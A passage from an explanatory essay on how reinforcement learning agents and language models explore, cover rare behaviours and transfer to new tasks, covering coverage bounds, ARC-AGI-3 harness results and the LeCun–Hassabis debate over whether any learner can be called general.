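C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

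where π_base is the base model and π* is the best policy once the penalty is included. It is a close relative of the ratio behind coverability in general reinforcement learning, with the base model in place of a dataset. They proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of responses of at least order

min(C, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward.

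Suppose a prompt has one correct response, which earns 1, and every other response earns 0. The base model gives the correct response with probability 1/1,000, and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies that response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and rescales the probabilities, so it answers correctly 96% of the time. C is then about 957, close to the thousand or so responses an agent would expect to draw before seeing a correct one. If the base probability is one in a billion and β is 0.02, C is about a billion.

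The theorem is about computation, and the amount of reward data needed can be quite different. Foster and colleagues cite an existing method that needs rewards for only about d²/ε² responses, however poor the coverage, where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is the tolerated shortfall. An agent may need feedback on only a few well-chosen responses but still have to draw an enormous number to find them. A simpler and more common method, which tests whatever the current model produces, can need about C rewards as well.

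Two assumptions limit the conclusion that a good base model is necessary. Foster and colleagues study policies that adjust the base model through a weighted sum of fixed features, which is much simpler than retraining a whole network. They also assume that the algorithm can get responses only by sampling from the base model or its adjusted versions. The theorem would not cover a program that searched for proofs by some other method.

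Coverage is also sufficient within the framework. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose data needs don't depend on C and whose running time is polynomial in C and the other quantities. With further assumptions about the value function, the relevant ratio is for single tokens instead of whole responses, and it can be much smaller. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, but the ratio at each step is at most 2. For the same reason, the 30-step combination lock was easy when the agent could see where it had gone wrong.

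### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it directly. They used small language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and chose the exact words of a film quotation about a box of chocolates as the target. They left one version of each model unmodified, trained a second on the target mixed with other film quotations to make it produce the target more often, and trained a third to avoid it. They then gave all three the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only responses that contained the full quotation.

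They repeated the experiment with a competition problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. This time they also tried a denser reward, which gave partial credit for reaching any of five steps in the solution. The table shows the percentage of successful responses before and after reinforcement learning.

| Target, model and reward | Suppressed | Unmodified | Raised |
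|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B, full match only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 42.8 → 100 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B, full match only | 0 → 0 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B, full match only | 0 → 0 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B, full match only | 0 → 0 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B, final answer only | 0 → 0 | 3.92 → 10.2 | 26.6 → 85.9 |
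| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B, partial credit | 0 → 0 | 3.92 → 92.2 | 26.6 → 86.7 |

The quotation results fit the theory well. A model that succeeded 3.52% of the time earned a reward about once in 28 responses and learned quickly after a slow start. A model that succeeded 0.31% of the time earned one about once in 323 responses and barely improved in the training it received. Size did not make up for a lack of successes, since the largest model never produced the quotation and so never learned it.

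Partial credit took the unmodified model from 4% to 92% on the maths problem, and some of its solutions differed from the one used to train the raised version. A reward for getting closer to the quotation, measured by how many letters would have to change, likewise took the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%.

Clay and colleagues' experiment shows that a good intermediate reward greatly lowers the probability of a behaviour that an agent needs to start with. Their table doesn't support their stronger conclusion that a dense enough reward can teach behaviour with "negligible support" in the base model. The models that learned this way started at 0.48% and 3.92%, which is rare but not absent. The suppressed maths model, which started at zero in 128 attempts, never gave the right answer even with partial credit. Its average partial credit rose to about 0.6, so it was relearning some of the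 steps, and longer training might have taught it the rest.

In all of these runs the model was tested on the target it had been rewarded for, so the results are about discovering a behaviour and provide little evidence about transferring it. Another of their experiments shows that higher test scores are not necessarily evidence of transfer. They trained a maths-focused Qwen model on 100 maths prompts with *random* rewards, and its scores on maths tests rose, apparently because training strengthened answers it was already likely to give. The same training cut a different model's score on school maths problems from 86% to about 32%.

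An agent can also look for unfamiliar responses on purpose. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that standard methods make no progress if the starting model almost never earns a reward. They add a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from those of the other responses. This bonus is essentially the one Jin and colleagues used for linear MDPs, with features taken from the language model. On a set of competition problems, a model trained with the bonus solved as many within 80 attempts as the same model trained without it solved within 256.

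This is one way pretraining can help with actions the agent hasn't tried. The network's features indicate which responses are nearly the same, so the agent needn't test them all. But the agent still uses the bonus to choose among responses the model can produce, and the bonus doesn't remove the lower bound on how many responses the agent must draw.

### Unfamiliar games, engineering work and easy questions

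ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known current test of how agents handle new environments. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Models get a text version of each frame and, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, aren't told how they will be scored. When the test launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), which runs it, reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models.

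Those scores are long out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026.

The scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with the second harness.

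Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

The number of actions an agent takes is more relevant than its score to whether it needs exhaustive experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra, with the second harness, used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that tried every action in every state would need vastly more. Astra's notes suggest how it managed with so few. It used a compact code of its own to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked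 out and the moves it planned. These notes are a lossy summary of everything it had seen on the screen.

The games are also a favourable case because they are deterministic, they have definite goals, and a player loses little by making a bad move. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence.

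According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These few successes can't show how often the models fail at such engineering projects.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme, with 544 questions that nearly anyone can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%, when scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

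Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the models found the variants harder than the original questions. Each of the five models succeeded at least once in every family, so the failures weren't due to a lack of ability.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that the models made significant progress over the previous six months. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and an agent that misreads the switch panel will choose badly however well it has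 learned the rule. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### Transfer or coverage?

In these results, the agents may be transferring what they have learned to new situations, or their training may have been so broad that few test situations are new in any way that matters.

The second explanation can't be literally true, because there are far too many possible prompts, screens and Go positions for training to have included more than a tiny fraction of them. It must mean that training included situations similar enough to those in the test. But an agent that draws on similar situations is already generalising, which is enough to answer the argument that an agent must visit every state-action pair. The remaining dispute is about how far agents can generalise from their training, and in particular whether they can handle a new kind of rule or only new cases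 and new combinations of familiar rules.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.26% to nearly 100% within six months gives some support to the coverage explanation. OpenAI mentions 25 demonstration games that anyone can play. A developer could generate thousands more in the same style, and Procgen suggests that training on them would work. Some models also do well on the older ARC tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids, but very badly on the new one. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it learned about inferring rules from examples did not carry over to the games.

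But the effect of the harness is evidence that training on similar games doesn't explain the whole rise. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so its extra failures in the standard harness came from losing track of its own reasoning, not from a lack of similar games in training. Some of the earlier models' failures may have had the same cause.

Open problems are better evidence of transfer, since their answers can't have been in the training data. Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. As with most solutions by human physicists, the techniques may all have been familiar, and the solutions don't show how far the models had to go beyond them.

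Current agents clearly transfer knowledge to situations that differ in their details, and very probably to new combinations of familiar parts. It is much less certain whether they can cope with unfamiliar kinds of rules, because outsiders seldom know what the largest models were trained on.

The most direct way to test whether coverage explains a model's performance is to remove every example involving one kind of rule from a known training set, retrain the model and test it on that rule. Performance should fall towards chance if it depends on having seen close examples, but only a little if the model can transfer from more distant ones. Clay and colleagues did something like this for a single quotation and a single problem. Doing it for a whole kind of rule is feasible with small models, but retraining a leading model for each test would be extremely expensive.

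A cheaper test is to write tasks in a new format and run existing models on them once, before any developer has seen the format. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 tested the models of March 2026 in this way, and they failed. It would now be informative to test a model like GPT-6.2 on the first day of an equally unfamiliar successor to ARC-AGI-3. Convincing evidence would require several unrelated formats, because a harness can change the score so much.

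Researchers can also test a model on variants of a question, if they separate the effect of wording from random error. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines the *reliability gap* as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one variation minus the share it gets right in all of them. Random errors and dependence on familiar wording both widen this gap, but we can tell them apart by repeating each variant. Suppose a model answers four versions of a question ten times each and is right 30 times out of 40. If it gets seven or eight right on every version, its errors are probably random. If it gets ten right on three versions and none on the fourth, it depends on something in the wording, as we would expect if it had learned the familiar forms of the question instead of how to answer it.

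Researchers could also change a rule partway through a game. At the switch panel, the reward might depend on switch 7 for 200 rounds and then on switch 12. An agent that only recognises a pattern from training will go on following switch 7, while one that keeps inferring the rule from its results should recover within a few dozen rounds. The change would have to be of a kind the agent hadn't practised, because training with many similar changes could teach it to expect them.

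## Whether a specialised learner can count as general

Today's AI agents, like people, can handle many unfamiliar tasks but are much better at some than others. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued publicly about whether such a learner can be called general.

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans, who only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

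Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted brains and AI foundation models as general because he saw them as approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation). As for chess, he thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and airliners, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

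### What unlimited time leaves out

A tabular learner can meet Hassabis's standard on the panel of 30 switches. It will learn any reward rule once it has seen every setting, which takes about 730 years on average. An agent that assumes linear rewards can learn a linear rule in two minutes. The ability to learn something eventually doesn't distinguish these two agents, so it is almost useless for predicting what a bounded agent will achieve.

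Being an approximate Turing machine isn't enough for learning. A phone is one, and it can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program first. A learner has to find the right program from data, and Putnam showed that no single computable learner can do so for every computable pattern, even with unlimited time.

In a related reply, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but the size of the fraction matters little because nearly all possible problems are patternless lists that nobody needs to learn.

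Hassabis's remark about chess and airliners is a better argument than the one about Turing machines, because it concerns what bounded brains achieved in a limited time. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. But losing to a computer doesn't show that Carlsen failed to learn chess. Designing an airliner is among the tasks people evolved for only if we describe those tasks as broadly as "planning" and "spatial reasoning", which would make their range very general.

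### Why a specialist's lead proves little

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will win because resources are limited. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task falls to zero. Training one network on several tasks can also cause *negative transfer*, where it does worse on some of them because they compete for capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they conclude that the same AI should not also fold our laundry.

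The argument about energy applies only to infinitely many tasks. In the building with 1,000 switch panels, an agent with enough memory can learn all the linear rules in 124,000 tries, or about a day and a half at one try a second, and the rules fit in half a megabyte. If the panels have something in common, the agent needs even less time and memory. Learning many tasks becomes impractical when each is as hard as a panel with unrelated settings, but then even a specialist can't learn one in a reasonable time.

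A specialist can still be much faster. Suppose an agent starts with the rule "action 2 if switch k is on, otherwise action 1" and only has to find k. If it can set the switches, it turns half of them on, tries action 2 and learns which half contains k. Repeating this on that half finds k in at most five tries, compared with 124 for the generalist, which allows any linear rule. The generalist still finishes in two minutes. It can also try the specialist's method first, check the answer on five more settings and fall back on its own method if the check fails. This adds at most ten tries.

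Ebtekar and colleagues show that a specialist's total log loss in prediction can be lower than their ideal learner's by at most roughly the extra information in the specialist's code. If that information is a million bits, the specialist's lead over a billion predictions averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. A real generalist may be further behind because, unlike the ideal learner, it has limited computation.

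Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They argue that a protein-folding system will need less built-in knowledge of proteins as computing power grows, but will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This is plausible for a system that has to be the best at one task, but it doesn't show that a broader system must be bad at that task.

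They also concede that a broad system might match a specialist if it contains specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. This weakens their case considerably, because a user who needs help with both proteins and laundry has no reason to care whether the answers come from one set of weights or several.

### When tasks compete for capacity

Negative transfer occurs, but Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help if the tasks share structure. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) worked out when limited capacity forces an agent to do worse on one task in order to do better on another.

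The paper's simplest example is a corridor with two rewards. If both are to the agent's right, it can collect them by always moving right, so its policy needs no information about where it is. If one is on each side, the agent has to turn round at some point, and its policy needs one bit of information to choose between the two directions. An agent with less capacity has to favour one reward at the expense of the other.

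They then used a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in the centre, and the goal appears in one of two known cells. The agent's state includes which of the two it is, but an agent with limited capacity can't make full use of this information. Instead of training agents, Turner and colleagues calculated the policy that best imitates the optimal one at each level of capacity. They found three kinds of behaviour:

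- With enough capacity, the agent goes straight to whichever goal is present.
- With too little capacity and one goal that is nearer or more frequent, it specialises in that goal.
- With too little capacity and two equally attractive goals, it hedges by moving towards each half the time.

A task that needs more information for perfect play doesn't always lose more performance when capacity is limited. If the goals are on opposite edges, one bit is almost enough for perfect play, but performance drops sharply below that. Goals in adjacent corners need more information for perfect play, yet an agent with very little capacity does better on them because some moves help it reach either goal.

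Turner and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost. If D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's, the loss is at most

√D / (√2 × (1 − γ)²)

where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10, and the bound exceeds this as soon as D is above 0.02. The theorem therefore says little about agents with a severe shortage of capacity, and the evidence about them comes from the grid.

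Turner and colleagues' error measure, D, also encourages hedging, because it becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the optimal policy requires. Suppose an agent has one chance to go left or right and can't tell which is correct, but right is correct 70% of the time. Always going right succeeds 70% of the time, so an agent that only maximised reward would specialise completely. The policy with the smallest D goes right only 70% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time.

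The main result doesn't depend on this choice. Tasks conflict when they require different actions and the agent lacks the capacity to tell them apart. Two switch panels with opposite rules conflict only for an agent that can't remember which panel it is at, and one more bit of memory removes the conflict. Negative transfer is therefore evidence that a particular system has too little capacity or uses it badly, and a larger or better-trained system may not have the problem.

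### "General" as a matter of degree

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to François Chollet's 2019 claim that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. They call this a contradiction in terms, because an ability restricted to some tasks isn't general.

Ordinary usage supports Chollet's view. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, and a general store doesn't sell everything. "General" here means covering a wide range compared with the alternatives. Genewein and colleagues likewise place human-level AI partway along a continuum that ends in universal AI. If generality is a matter of degree, though, we need a way to compare agents. An agent that can do everything another can and more is clearly more general. But bats can navigate by echolocation and people can do algebra, so to rank them we have to decide how much each ability counts.

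Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this ability by how fast the system learns new skills.

The goal of building a system that can learn each task when it needs to is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. If finite resources made breadth infeasible, they would make this goal infeasible too. Learning tasks as needed is more realistic than mastering them all at once, but the system still needs a way of learning that works across an enormous range of tasks. This goal is close to what Hassabis means by general intelligence, with a time limit added.

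The time limit is an improvement because it separates the agent that takes two minutes to learn a panel from the one that takes 730 years. But speed alone can mislead, because an agent that already has the panel's rule stored needs no time to adapt and would score higher than one that works out the rule in two minutes. Chollet's definition deals with this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, apart from the word "general" and Chollet's use of humans as the benchmark. They leave open which tasks count as useful, so two people could use their measure and rank the same systems differently.

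### One method or many

The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two models of how a general intelligence might work internally. On the *compact* model, a single efficient method works for most real-world problems. On the *ensemble* model, general intelligence consists of many narrow methods and a procedure that selects them, combines them or creates new ones.

The models have different implications for transfer. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting one kind of thing should reliably get better at predicting others. If it is an ensemble, the improvement may not carry over to others, and the system has to learn each new field separately.

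The essay leans towards the ensemble model, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. However, in people born blind, the brain region that normally handles vision can take on other work, such as reading braille. This suggests that the specialised parts may come from a more general way of learning.

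A commenter on the essay distinguished an ensemble with a fixed set of skills from one that can create a new specialised skill for almost any task. In the second kind, improving the process that creates skills would help with many tasks. The essay's author replied that this improvement would make the system learn new fields faster, but would not make it more accurate in the fields it already knows.

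Both can be right, as the building with 1,000 panels shows. Suppose that after 50 panels an agent notices that a single switch always decides between actions 1 and 2. It can then learn each new panel in five tries instead of 124, but its performance on the first 50 doesn't change. Knowing which switch matters on panel 51 also doesn't help it find the one on panel 52. We would therefore find a great deal of transfer if we tested how quickly the agent learns, but none if we tested only whether skill at one panel carries over to another. The brain evidence is mostly about where people keep their skills, so it can't rule out a general method of acquiring them.

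The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more practical doubt in 2014, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He thought general intelligence was possible but wondered whether generalists might be hopelessly weak compared with specialists. In his example, an AI's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. If scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort, the resulting powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided AI is the best one to build.

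The example also assumes that specialists combine badly. Joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. If the combined system kept both strengths, its power would be 50,000. Whether specialists are the better choice therefore depends mostly on how well they work together. AI agents that can write programs and use other software are evidence that specialists can work together well, at least when the work passes through text and code.

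In the comments, Wei Dai asked why, if specialists are so much better, evolution hadn't produced species specialised for work like chemical engineering before humans learned to do it. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is highly specialised, and that human success may show only that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot. His answer is compatible with Dai's point, because it implies that even a modest general ability can be worth having.

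Armstrong argued that AI researchers had made great progress on narrow systems since 1956 but very little on general ones, and that we should therefore lower our estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. By the same reasoning, we should now raise that estimate, because single models write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games.

### Whether current AI already qualifies

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, of the same university, describes their standard as strong performance in each of several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no person achieves either, or a humanlike way of thinking, because the human brain is only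 one possible design.

They considered three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. Another San Diego study had found that people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next level is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two levels.

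Inferring broad ability from a few impressive results is reasonable for people, but it may not work as well for AI. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also count the coffee mugs in a picture. Armstrong pointed out that mental abilities are correlated in humans but need not be in AIs, so we have to test more of a model's abilities directly.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at the standards each side uses.

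| Who | What "general" requires | Do humans qualify? | Did AI qualify in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Solving every problem | No | No |
| Hassabis, on architecture | Being able to learn anything computable, given unlimited resources | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis, on AGI | Doing nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes | Yes |

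A month after calling foundation models approximate Turing machines, Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The two statements are consistent only if he was applying a different standard in each.

LeCun objects largely to the word "general". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he disagreed with that word but had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis also expects human-level AI, and at the start of 2026 both men thought it had not arrived.

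They could still disagree about how to build it. LeCun thinks it needs several conceptual breakthroughs, including systems that plan by making predictions about an abstract summary of the world instead of every detail. Goldfeder and colleagues add that language models are unreliable over long tasks because errors accumulate. In the version they attribute to LeCun, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

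(1 − e)^n

A coding agent can run tests and fix what fails, so a single mistake need not ruin a long task. Genewein and colleagues report that AI converted Bun, a program with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If mistakes could never be corrected, an error rate of one in a million tokens would make an answer of five million tokens correct less than 1% of the time.

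LeCun could answer that the formula is about *pure* language models. In the interview, he said that models which generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models. If so, the success of today's agents doesn't refute the formula, but the formula also no longer has much bearing on the systems developers are building.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, thought AI still could not produce real breakthroughs or learn from experience. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the proof checker Lean has verified, is a breakthrough in at least one field. Learning from experience is harder to judge, and is what Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. GPT-6 Astra's notes on unfamiliar games let it learn from experience without any change to its weights, but that learning lasts only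 as long as the model can access the notes.
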